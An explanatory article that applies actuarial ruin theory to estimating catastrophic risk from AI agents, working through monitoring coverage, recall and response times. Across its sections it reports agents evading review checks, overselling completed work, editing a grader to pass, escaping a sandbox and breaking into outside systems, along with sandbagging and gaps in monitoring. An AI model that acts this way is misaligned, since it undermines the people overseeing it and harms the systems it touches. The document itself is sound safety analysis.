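# Ruin probability models for monitoring AI agents across millions of episodes

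## How ruin theory maps onto monitoring AI agents

Ruin theory is the branch of actuarial mathematics centered on the probability that an insurance company ever runs out of money. The company starts with a reserve, collects premiums at a steady rate, and pays claims of unpredictable size at unpredictable times. Its balance at any moment is the starting reserve plus all premiums received minus all claims paid. Actuaries call this balance, tracked over time, the surplus process. If it ever drops below zero, the company has failed, even if next month's premiums would have covered the gap.

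A company that runs many AI agents faces a similar problem. An agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands or send payments as well as produce text. Occasionally an agent does something harmful. Monitoring stops some of these actions, but others cause damage, which people repair at a limited rate. The company wants to know how likely it is that, over millions of runs, the damage will ever exceed what the company can bear.

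### The insurer's problem and its history

In the standard model, claims arrive independently at a constant average rate, and the size of each claim is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The total is then a compound Poisson process. Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary, described an insurer's total claims this way in his 1903 doctoral thesis, before anyone had defined such a process. According to Englund and Martin-Löf in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, he studied the ruin probability later, in work from 1926 that set a continuous inflow of premiums against the irregular outflow of claims. Lundberg published much of this in Swedish and in his own notation, and many scholars gave up trying to read him. Harald Cramér, a Swedish mathematician, could decipher the work and turned it into a coherent theory in monographs of 1930 and 1955. Textbooks now call the result the Cramér–Lundberg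 model.

An insurer whose premiums only just match expected claims is certain to fail eventually. Charging more than that brings the probability of ruin below one. If very large claims are also rare enough, Lundberg's upper bound on that probability shrinks exponentially as the reserve grows.

*Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) lists several recent variants of the ruin model. One lets the number of customers change over time. Another uses a weaker notion called Parisian ruin, where the company fails only if its balance stays negative for long enough. Both would suit AI deployments, where the number of agents rarely stays constant and a company might survive a brief overshoot.

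### The same process for AI agents

A fictional company, whose figures are also invented, runs 10 million coding-agent episodes a year, which is an ordinary scale for a large developer. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs over five months, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts.

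An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from start to finish, and N is the number of episodes. An *attempt* is an action by the agent that would cause unauthorised harm if nothing stopped it, whether or not the agent intended harm. An agent that deletes a customer database has made an attempt even if it only misread a file path. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) likewise counts any action aimed outside an agent's permitted scope, whatever the cause. Ignoring intent makes attempts easier to measure, since logs record actions far more reliably than motives. The chance of an attempt per episode is a, and the number of attempts per unit of time is λ. Suppose a is 1 in 100,000 at the fictional company, so that λ is 100 a year.

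A *catch* is an attempt that monitoring stops before it does damage, and the catch rate, c, is the share of attempts that are caught. The OpenAI system that Tarre described reviewed agents' sessions after they had ended. An alert at that stage may make the repair quicker and cheaper, but if the harm has already happened, the alert counts as part of recovery and does not increase c.

An attempt that gets through is a *miss*, and misses take the place of claims. The expected number of misses is N × a × (1 − c). With a catch rate of 90%, the company should expect 10 a year.

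Each miss causes some *damage*, X, with mean m. If m is $50,000, expected damage is $500,000 a year. Damage can vary widely between misses, since most might waste a few hours of someone's time and a rare one might cost millions.

In insurance, the *reserve*, u, is money in an account. For the company running agents, it is the total unrepaired loss the company can bear before the outcome counts as a catastrophe. Somebody has to decide where that line falls, and for some harms, such as deaths, critics can reasonably object that no reserve exists. In this example, u is $5 million. The catastrophic share, q, is the share of misses that each cause enough damage to exceed the reserve on their own. For this company, it is 1 in 1,000.

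*Recovery* replaces premium income. The recovery rate, r, is the loss that the company can repair or absorb per unit of time by restoring backups, replacing leaked passwords or paying compensation out of ordinary revenue. The load, ρ = λ(1 − c)m / r, is expected damage divided by recovery. If r is $1 million a year, ρ is 0.5. The company repairs damage faster than it arrives, on average, as long as ρ is below 1. Otherwise, ruin is eventually certain.

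Insurers also limit how much a policy pays. The counterpart for AI agents is a *damage cap*, M, an enforced upper limit on the loss from one miss, or from all misses in a period. One example is a spending limit on an agent's account. Unlike an insurer, which can rely on a contract, the company running the agents has to rely on software and permissions, which sometimes fail. The cap leak rate, ε, is the share of misses for which the cap does not hold.

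*Ruin*, finally, is the event that unrepaired damage ever exceeds the reserve.

| Insurer | Company running agents | Symbol | Fictional company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Miss | rate λ(1 − c) | 100 attempts a year, 90% caught, 10 misses |
| Claim size | Damage | X, mean m | $50,000 on average |
| Starting reserve | Unrepaired loss it can bear | u | $5 million |
| Claim larger than the reserve | Catastrophic miss | share q | 1 miss in 1,000 |
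| Premium income | Recovery | r | $1 million a year |
| Claims relative to premiums | Load | ρ | 0.5 |
| Policy limit | Damage cap | M | none to begin with |
| Balance below zero | Unrepaired damage above the reserve | | ruin |

The analogy is imperfect in at least one way that affects the mathematics. An insurer keeps the premiums from a quiet year and starts the next with a larger balance, but once a repair team has fixed everything, its balance is u and can't rise further. According to Englund and Martin-Löf, Lundberg saw a related problem in insurance and pointed out that the premium rate has to vary to keep the surplus from overflowing.

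A company running agents cannot permanently outgrow the risk of ruin the way an insurer with a healthy margin might, so it is certain to be ruined eventually if damage can exceed u at all. The useful figure is therefore the probability of ruin over a stated number of years. The textbook ruin probability still has a meaning, however. By a known equality with queueing theory, it is the long-run share of time that the backlog of unrepaired damage would exceed u if the company kept operating after ruin.

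### One large failure, or many smaller ones

A single miss that costs more than $5 million would ruin the fictional company. It expects 10 misses a year, and 1 in 1,000 is that large, so the probability of this happening is about 1% in any one year. Smaller misses can also ruin the company if they come close together. Three $2 million misses within a few months would be enough, because the first two would use up most of the reserve and the company repairs only $1 million a year.

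It is worth keeping these apart because the available levers act on them differently:

- Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of misses. That halves the yearly chance of a single ruinous failure, to about 0.5%, and also halves the load.
- Doubling the recovery rate halves the load too, but does nothing about a $6 million failure that strikes when the reserve is full.
- A cap of $1 million per miss removes ruin by a single failure for as long as the cap holds. Accumulation remains possible, though it would now take at least six misses in close succession.
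- A cap of $10 million leaves the chance of ruin by a single failure exactly where it was, since any loss above $5 million is already ruinous.

A cap on the loss from each failure can prevent a single failure from causing ruin only if the cap is below the reserve. It helps most when a few very large losses dominate the risk. Better detection helps whether ruin would come from one failure or from many that add up, but only in proportion to the misses it removes. A larger reserve also helps in both cases, if the company can get one.

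A Brownian approximation treats damage as a smooth flow with random variation around its average. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that, for insurers' reserves, this approximation significantly underestimated the probability of large losses compared with the Cramér–Lundberg model. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, one large claim can cut the reserve at once, whereas in the approximation the reserve has to drift down against incoming premiums. A company that watches only the average monthly damage from its AI agents risks the same mistake, mostly by underestimating the chance of a single large failure.

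### Why a yearly or per-episode figure is not enough

Risk assessments often end with an expected loss. In *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, Srivastava (2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the controls, and the expected severity of the harm. In the terms above, this is roughly a × (1 − c) × m, or five cents per episode at the fictional company.

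An expected loss of five cents per episode can carry very different risks of ruin. If every miss cost exactly $50,000, ruin would require more than 100 unrepaired misses at once, which is hardly conceivable at 10 misses a year. If the company instead suffered one $10 million miss every 20 years on average, its expected loss would still be $500,000 a year, but the first miss would ruin it. Srivastava recognizes this and distinguishes expected loss from stressed and tail loss.

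Stating the probability of ruin directly is better than stating an expected loss, but it still leaves the time horizon unspecified. At the fictional company, each episode has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophic miss. At 10 million episodes a year, the chance of at least one such miss is about 1% over one year and about 9.5% over ten. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a study of weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, makes the same point about its headline number, which is the risk of failure in one instance of oversight. If instances recur at regular intervals and any failure means permanent loss of control, the probability of keeping control falls exponentially with time.

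One year's figure also doesn't carry over to the next when the number of episodes is growing. In September 2026, GitHub, the code-hosting site, counted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to code) that began with an agent's draft, roughly six times the number in March (EconoTimes, 2026, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft*). Growth can be even faster inside a single firm. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates that rate for the company's researchers, measuring usage at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. If the fictional company's episodes doubled each year, with every other input fixed, its chance of a single ruinous failure within five years would be about 27%, compared with about 5% at constant volume.

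When damage accumulates, the risk also depends on history. A company that begins the year with $4 million of unrepaired damage is in a much worse position than one that begins with none, even if their agents and monitors are identical, so no single yearly risk figure describes both.

### What is old mathematics and what is recent

The surplus process, the certainty of ruin without a margin, Lundberg's bound and the equality with queueing theory are all textbook results, decades old. These theorems hold wherever their assumptions hold, but whether AI agents satisfy those assumptions is much less settled. For example, failures that share a cause would violate the requirement that claims arrive independently.

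The application to AI is recent, and different authors have worked on different parts of it. Bouke's model comes closest to describing how misses arrive. In it, the chance that an agent escapes its permitted scope at a given step is the chance that it attempts something out of scope multiplied by the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. The second factor plays much the same role as 1 − c above, although Bouke uses a separate term for a monitor that terminates the run. He also extends the calculation to many agents running at once. But his model doesn't assign a size to escapes, so it has no losses that a reserve could absorb or that could be repaired.

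*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes a recovery term, but only within a single run. If each step is independently correct 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. When the model allows for repair, an error contaminates the run and the agent then either recovers or fails, and long-run survival depends mainly on how quickly detection leads to recovery. This lends some support to the view that r deserves as much attention as c, though it concerns steps within a run and provides little direct evidence about losses across millions of runs.

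*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses the insurers' vocabulary most openly. It proposes software that prices each consequential action before it runs and allows it only if the price fits within the remaining reserve budget. Otherwise the software substitutes something safer, such as a draft for a human to approve. Across four test environments, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' requested authority varied 22-fold, which suggests that a sensible reserve u for one kind of work may be badly wrong for another. However, Chen's reserve limits actions in advance, whereas the reserve in ruin theory absorbs losses after they occur. Srivastava's framework includes a control similar to a damage cap, which limits the size, rate, scope and duration of any single failure. Srivastava states that no part of the framework has been empirically validated.

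None of these four works combines attempts, catches, damage, reserve and recovery in a single process. The full mapping in the table adapts the insurer's model, and the old theorems support it only to the extent that its inputs can be measured. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 and found that none reported all the fields needed to estimate his model. A ruin model needs damage sizes and a recovery rate in addition to those fields.

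## From a failure rate per episode to a risk over millions of episodes

The probability of ruin by a single failure is the easiest part of the model to calculate, because it depends only on the number of episodes (N), the chance of an attempt (a), the catch rate (c) and the catastrophic share (q). The recovery rate and the sizes of ordinary losses don't affect it.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

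An episode ends in catastrophe if the agent makes an attempt, monitoring fails to stop it, and the damage exceeds the reserve. The chance of all this in one episode is a(1 − c)q. If episodes are independent, the chance of getting through N of them without a catastrophe is 1 − a(1 − c)q multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − a(1 − c)q)^N

When the chance per episode is tiny, this is almost exactly

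1 − exp(−N a (1 − c) q)

because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The product N a (1 − c) q is the expected number of catastrophic misses. The second formula is the chance that a Poisson variable with that mean is not zero, hence its name, the Poisson approximation. If the chance per episode is one in a billion, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a billion over a billion episodes.

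Suppose the fictional company still runs 10 million episodes a year and a is still 1 in 100,000, but the catch rate is now 99% and q is 1%. The company expects 100 attempts and one miss a year, and its yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 1%. This is the same as when c was 90% and q was 1 in 1,000, because the risk per episode is the product of a, the miss rate and q, which hasn't changed. Over a billion episodes, the company expects one catastrophic miss, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some possible histories have two or more catastrophes and others have none.

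Even with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per episode, a large enough operation will probably have one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar target from the US aviation regulator of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An episode isn't a flight hour, but the risk adds up in the same way as the number of episodes grows.

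The table keeps a at 1 in 100,000 and q at 1%, and varies the volume and the catch rate.

| Episodes | Chance of catastrophe, c = 99% | Chance of catastrophe, c = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 63% |

While the risk is small, it is close to N a (1 − c) q, so it is proportional to each factor. Halving the attempt rate, the share of attempts missed or the catastrophic share halves the risk. A tenfold increase in episodes cancels a tenfold cut in the share of attempts missed, which is why each figure in the right-hand column reappears one row higher on the left. At the monthly doubling that Emberson estimated for OpenAI, a tenfold increase would take a little over three months.

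The risk stops being proportional to the miss rate once a catastrophe is likely. At a billion episodes and a 99% catch rate, halving the miss rate lowers the risk from 63% to 39%, and at 10 billion episodes it makes almost no difference.

### Thinning

The same result holds in continuous time, which is how actuaries usually write it. Attempts arrive as a Poisson process, meaning independently of each other and at a constant average rate λ. If monitoring removes each attempt with the same probability c, independently of the rest, the missed attempts form another Poisson process with rate λ(1 − c). Probabilists call this thinning.

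To see why it works, take a year in which the number of attempts is Poisson with mean λ. Given n attempts, the number of misses is binomial, as if the company had tossed n coins that each come up "miss" with probability 1 − c. The chance of exactly k misses is then the sum, over every n from k upwards, of

[e^(−λ) λ^n / n!] × [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × (1 − c)^k × c^(n − k)

The n! cancels and the terms in c sum to e^(λc), which leaves e^(−λ(1 − c)) (λ(1 − c))^k / k!, a Poisson distribution with mean λ(1 − c). If each miss is independently catastrophic with probability q, thinning again gives a Poisson distribution for the catastrophic misses, with mean λ(1 − c)q.

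Monitoring of this kind makes catastrophic misses less frequent, but the waiting time for one is still exponentially distributed. At the fictional company, they come once a century on average. If the rates stayed the same, fifty years without one would not change the odds of one in the following year.

Under thinning, the number of catches in a month is also independent of the number of misses. If the company knew λ and c exactly, a month with three times the usual alerts would be no reason to expect more misses. In practice it knows neither, so a surge of alerts is a reason to suspect that λ has risen.

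The assumption most likely to fail is that monitoring is equally likely to stop every attempt. Suppose 1% of attempts would be catastrophic, and monitoring stops 99% of the ordinary ones but only 90% of the catastrophic ones. Of 1,000 attempts, about 10 ordinary ones and one catastrophic one get through, so q is about 9% instead of 1%. The formula still works if q is the catastrophic share of missed attempts, as defined here. A company that estimated q from all attempts, including the ones it caught, would understate its risk about ninefold.

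### Episodes with unequal risks

Episodes also differ in risk, since an agent has far more opportunity to do harm when migrating a live database than when fixing a typo. In the general case, each query i has its own failure probability p_i, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of at least one failure as one minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). For small probabilities this is close to 1 − exp(−Σp_i), so the formula still works when risks are unequal, provided that a is the true average over the episodes the company will actually run.

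That average is hard to estimate. Suppose one task in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, on which the agent attempts something harmful 10% of the time, and it never does so on other tasks. The average is 1 in 100,000, as at the fictional company, but a test on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has about a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous kind.

Jones and colleagues sample many outputs for each test query, or read probabilities directly from the model, instead of recording a single pass or fail. They then fit a line to the ten highest-risk queries, on a transformed scale, and extend it to volumes they haven't tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse, such as requests for help making dangerous chemicals, came within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme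 value theory, the statistics of maxima, to a similar problem. It splits 7,725 paraphrased queries at random and uses 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest, with reliable results. In both studies, the test queries and the "deployment" queries come from the same source, which isn't guaranteed in a real deployment. Even a tenfold error in *a* changes the estimated risk of ruin by a factor of ten.

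### How often agents misbehave in real use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides one of the few measurements of agent misalignment in ordinary work. It was published by Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for analysing agents' behaviour, and covers about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A session is a whole conversation between a developer and an agent, so it is roughly equivalent to an episode. Zhang (2026) looked for overselling, where an agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

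A language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, judged each transcript against a written rubric. It recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant, such as disabling a check because it would block the agent, or consequential, such as pushing unreviewed code to production. Transluce had Claude Fable draft the rubrics from a description and annotated examples, revised them by hand, and tried them on 100 random sessions. During development, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could against each severe finding and decided whether the finding should stand. Transluce used the disagreements to revise the rubrics further.

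In one severe case, an agent removed the review requirement from a project's main branch, merged its own unreviewed code, and restored the requirement. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. In another case, an agent skipped the automatic checks, apparently out of habit, on a side branch that a person would still review. This counted as evasion, but not as a severe case.

| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
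|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Monitor evasion, all | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Overselling, all | 34.7% | 5.7% |

Chance can't explain the gap between the samples. If Transluce's own sessions had the public rate of severe evasion, we would expect about 70 of them to contain a case. If sessions are independent, the probability of finding none would then be about e^−70.

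The study doesn't test any explanation, but it offers some clues. An agent can evade a check only where one exists, and many sessions have none. One developer, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules, accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases. Without those 41, the public rate would be about 1.1%. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected the public sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had chosen to log their agents' work publicly, and they warn that these early adopters may not represent other users.

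Differences in the number of checks probably don't explain the whole gap, however. Overselling can happen without any check to evade, and it was still six times as common in the public sample. The tasks, the models and the users' habits may all have contributed. The ruin model's *a* therefore depends on the deployment as much as on the AI model, so a company that uses someone else's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 20.

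### Why most misbehaviour is far from catastrophe

Setting a to 1.9% in the formula without changing anything else would be a mistake. With c at 99% and q at 1%, the company would expect 19 catastrophic misses in 10 million episodes, and ruin would be practically certain. That is far from OpenAI's experience, in which the moderate-severity alerts that Tarre reported amount to at most about one per 20,000 runs.

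Severe monitor evasions aren't quite the same as attempts, either. Attempts include honest mistakes, which Transluce's rubric excludes from the severe category. The category does include flagrant conduct that did no damage, such as faking an approval record on a side branch. Because the judge counted evasions that had already happened, many of them are closer to misses than to attempts. If all of them were misses, 10 million episodes at the public rate would produce 190,000 misses. To keep the chance of catastrophe at 1%, no more than about one in 19 million of these misses could cause a loss larger than the reserve.

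The available evidence suggests that q is very small for this broad kind of misbehaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 real coding sessions, counting only those where the developer visibly objected. About 90% led only to extra effort or lost trust, and another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 breakdowns, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Even these presumably caused losses far below $5 million, so 0.07% is better read as a loose upper bound on q in that sample than as an estimate.

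This figure warrants some caution. The judging model's ratings of damage severity matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. About 5,800 of the sessions came from Baumann and colleagues' dataset, so the study isn't independent of Transluce's. A more fundamental problem is that the developers were usually there to intervene. Of the breakdowns whose endings Tang and colleagues could see, 91% required the developer to push back before the agent corrected them.

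Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, meaning single actions such as running a command or sending a message, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Both figures may change as people delegate more. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Tang and colleagues also found that when command-line agents did damage, it reached systems outside the project in 8% of cases, compared with under 2% for agents inside a code editor. They attribute this to command-line agents being able to do more kinds of things. A value of q measured under close supervision could therefore be much too low for agents working alone.

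A company can define attempts broadly, which gives a large a and a tiny q, or narrowly, which gives the reverse. Either definition works if a and q both use it. A narrow definition makes q large enough to estimate, but attempts are then rare, and their count depends heavily on where the company looks.

A failure rate per episode can depend heavily on which episodes are counted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had reached the internet during tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, which makes one incident per 47,000 runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the review had missed, and widened the search to roughly 481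 million transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the wider search found no others, which lowers the rate to one incident per 120 million transcripts.

The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, mainly because the wider search included a great many transcripts of other kinds of work. The rate with the smaller denominator is more informative for an agent that may be able to reach the internet. Neither rate measures how often agents make such attempts in ordinary deployment, since the transcripts came mostly from training runs and tests of hacking ability.

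### What the formula assumes

The formula treats a, c and q as constant. If they change in a known way, the risk can easily be added up episode by episode, but the changes are hard to predict. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message became less common between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of developers' explicit constraints made up a growing share of them. A new model can also suddenly reverse an improvement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (a restricted environment) to post its results on GitHub, where earlier models had given up. An attempt rate measured on the earlier models would have been of little use for predicting this one's behavior.

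The formula also treats episodes as independent. In Tang and colleagues' data, the chance of a breakdown was 52% if the previous session in the same project had contained one, and 34% otherwise. Some projects may be more prone to breakdowns, or one unresolved problem may cause several. For a given average number of catastrophes, such clustering makes both a run with none and several at once more likely than the formula implies.

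Finally, the formula keeps a, c and q the same in the next episode even when monitoring catches something. OpenAI, by contrast, paused access to its long-running model after seeing it work around restrictions. It then trained the model further and added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The original catches stopped the attempts themselves and also reduced the risk of later episodes, but a fixed catch rate accounts only for the stopped attempts.

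## What counts as a catch, and how often monitors catch

The fictional company's catch rates, 90% at first and then 99%, are made up. A real company is more likely to know its monitor's recall, the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags in tests. Recall is at best an upper limit on the catch rate, because flagging an action doesn't by itself stop it.

### A product of four factors

A monitor has to cover the episode and flag the attempt. Then a person or a program has to respond before the damage happens, and the response has to prevent it. The catch rate is therefore a product:

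c = coverage × recall × timeliness × containment

Each factor is a share of the attempts that passed the previous step. Timeliness, for example, is the share of *flagged* attempts that get a response in time. If the company measures the factors this way, their product is exact even when they influence one another.

Suppose the company has 100 attempts a year, coverage of 99%, recall of 95%, timeliness of 90% and containment of 95%.

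| Step | Attempts that reach it | Attempts lost there |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor covers the episode | 100 | 1.0 |
| The monitor flags the attempt | 99.0 | 5.0 |
| The response comes in time | 94.1 | 9.4 |
| The response contains the damage | 84.6 | 4.2 |
| Caught | 80.4 | |

The catch rate is about 80%, so the company should expect nearly 20 misses a year, instead of the five it would expect if it mistook recall for the catch rate. If 1 miss in 1,000 still exceeds the reserve, the yearly chance that a single failure ruins the company is about 2% instead of 0.5%. With the earlier figures for damage and recovery, the load is 0.98 instead of 0.25, so the company would repair damage barely faster than it occurred.

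A monitor with 100% recall would lower the expected misses from 19.6 to 15.4. Cutting the share of late responses from 10% to 5% would lower them to 15.1 and might well be easier.

### The assumptions behind the product

Srivastava uses nearly the same product in R-BED. His factors are the probabilities that monitoring detects a failure (d), that someone then intervenes in time (t), and that a timely intervention contains the failure (k here, because c already stands for the catch rate). His d includes both coverage and recall. He uses invented ranges of 70–90% for d and 60–80% for both t and k, which give a product between 25% and 58%.

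The product itself follows from the chain rule of probability. Srivastava keeps it apart from a further claim, which is that monitoring multiplies the chance that a failure leads to harm by 1 − dtk. He calls this a model and gives five assumptions that it needs:

- Monitoring must change neither the failure rate nor the severity of harm. In practice it often changes both. OpenAI retrained its long-running model after seeing it misbehave, which presumably lowered a, and a response that comes too late to prevent damage may still cut it short, which lowers m.
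- Contained failures must do no harm. If a response stops an agent after it has deleted one database out of ten, the company should record a miss with a smaller loss, rather than nine tenths of a catch.
- Uncontained failures must be as likely to cause harm as failures would be without monitoring. In other words, detection mustn't favour harmful failures or harmless ones.
- All the estimates must come from the same kinds of failure under the same conditions, and the baseline must include no detection or containment of its own. Suppose a company takes its baseline from coding sessions in which developers were watching, like those that Tang and colleagues studied. The developers had already stopped some failures, so a full catch rate on top would count their work twice.
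- Containment must come before harm. Restoring a backup afterwards counts as recovery.

If a policy contains harmful and harmless failures at different rates, the number of harmful failures that remain can be far above or below the formula's prediction. Suppose 50 of 100 failures would do harm, and the policy contains 80 of the 100. If it contains both kinds at the same rate, 10 harmful failures remain, as the formula predicts. If it contains all 50 harmless failures but only 30 of the harmful ones, 20 harmful failures remain, twice the prediction. If it contains all 50 harmful failures, no harmful failures remain.

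An attempt, as defined here, does harm unless something stops it, so the count excludes failures that would have been harmless anyway. Selection then affects the size of the damage, and therefore q. For example, the earlier monitor stopped 99% of ordinary attempts but only 90% of catastrophic ones.

In replays of OpenAI's long-running model, the new safeguards missed only low-severity actions, which is weak evidence that selection can work in the safer direction. But OpenAI replayed only a small set of situations, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. One of the low-severity actions was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill in its computing environment, but it did nothing because it timed out. If severity ratings are based on what happened rather than what could have happened, they depend partly on luck.

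### Coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

Outside evaluators later looked at a wider range of traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. For three weeks, one employee of each had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitor prompts, and the two interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitors covered.

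Cross (2026) reports in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* that about 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the company's stronger models through its Responses API, a general programming interface, the estimated share was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. These figures describe the system on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI was already changing it.

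In the worked example, lowering coverage from 99% to 94% would reduce the catch rate to 76%, and lowering it to 75% would reduce the catch rate to 61%. At 75% coverage, the company would expect 39 misses a year, even if its monitor performed just as well on the traffic it read.

The model's input is the share of *attempts* that monitors cover, but companies measure the share of traffic. The two are equal only if attempts are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. If agents in the unmonitored 1% of traffic make attempts at ten times the usual rate, about 9% of all attempts go unmonitored. A rate that high is plausible because unmonitored traffic may come from unusual setups that also lack other safeguards.

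A company may also be unaware of a gap in what it reviews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company's first review missed one of the four break-ins. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found an incident from January. A reviewing model that judged transcripts better would still have missed this incident, because it never saw those transcripts.

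The wider search that followed had two stages. The first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. In the second, Claude read the 9.2 million flagged in the first. This is a sensible way to search many transcripts without having Claude read them all, but it misses any incident that leaves none of the chosen signs.

### Recall on labelled transcripts

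Measuring recall requires knowing which transcripts contain misbehaviour. METR's MALT dataset, made for this purpose, consists of logs from leading models working on METR's benchmark tasks. Human reviewers labelled misbehaviour in some of the logs, and in October 2025 METR tested how well AI monitors could find the same cases.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran these tests with two of the original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They stayed close to METR's original prompt to keep the results comparable.

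A monitor could reach 100% recall by flagging every transcript, so its recall means little without its false-positive rate, the share of innocent transcripts it flags. Hall and Thompson therefore compared monitors at a false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, the best monitors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score on its task, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' summary of the study, gives figures of about 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging.

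In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. It found that it shared a software library with the grader, and it edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Its reasoning described this, and every monitor flagged the case.

Recall differs between the two kinds of misbehaviour, so the figure to put into the formula depends on the mix of attempts in a deployment. If they were split evenly, recall would be about 90%. The sandbagging cases are also mostly artificial. The usual method was to instruct a model to sabotage its task and then edit those instructions out of its recorded reasoning, and nobody knows how closely this resembles unprompted sandbagging. Cheating on a benchmark also isn't an attempt in the ruin model's sense, because it harms nobody outside the test.

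Hall and Thompson wanted to try Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as monitors, but both refused to label the logs. They suspect a different prompt would have solved this. A company that met such refusals in live monitoring would have to count each refused episode as unmonitored, at least until another monitor had read it.

Companies also test monitors on their own past incidents. As of March, OpenAI's monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and others they hadn't. That is mildly reassuring, but employees presumably report the most visible cases, so recall on those is likely to be higher than recall on all attempts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests that use simulated attacks and audits of current traffic as well as recorded incidents. Auditing a random sample of unflagged episodes could provide an estimate of what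 the monitors miss, though the sample would need to be very large if attempts are rare.

### False alarms and the limits of review

A 5% false-positive rate would overwhelm the fictional company. Across 10 million episodes a year, its monitor would raise 500,000 false alarms, nearly one a minute. With 100 real attempts a year and 95% recall, only about one alarm in 5,300 would be real.

The proportion of alarms that are real catches depends mostly on how common misbehaviour is. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study. With near-perfect recall and a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio implies misbehaviour in about one transcript in 30. At the fictional company, misbehaviour occurs in one transcript in 100,000.

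If a person needed half an hour for each alarm, the company would need about 140 full-time reviewers. This would be hard to justify by expected loss alone. Without monitoring, the 100 attempts would do $5 million of damage in a year, so reviewing 500,000 alarms would cost more than it could save if each review cost more than $10. But the company might reasonably pay far more than that to reduce the risk of ruin, because the yearly chance of a ruinous failure would be about 9.5% without monitoring.

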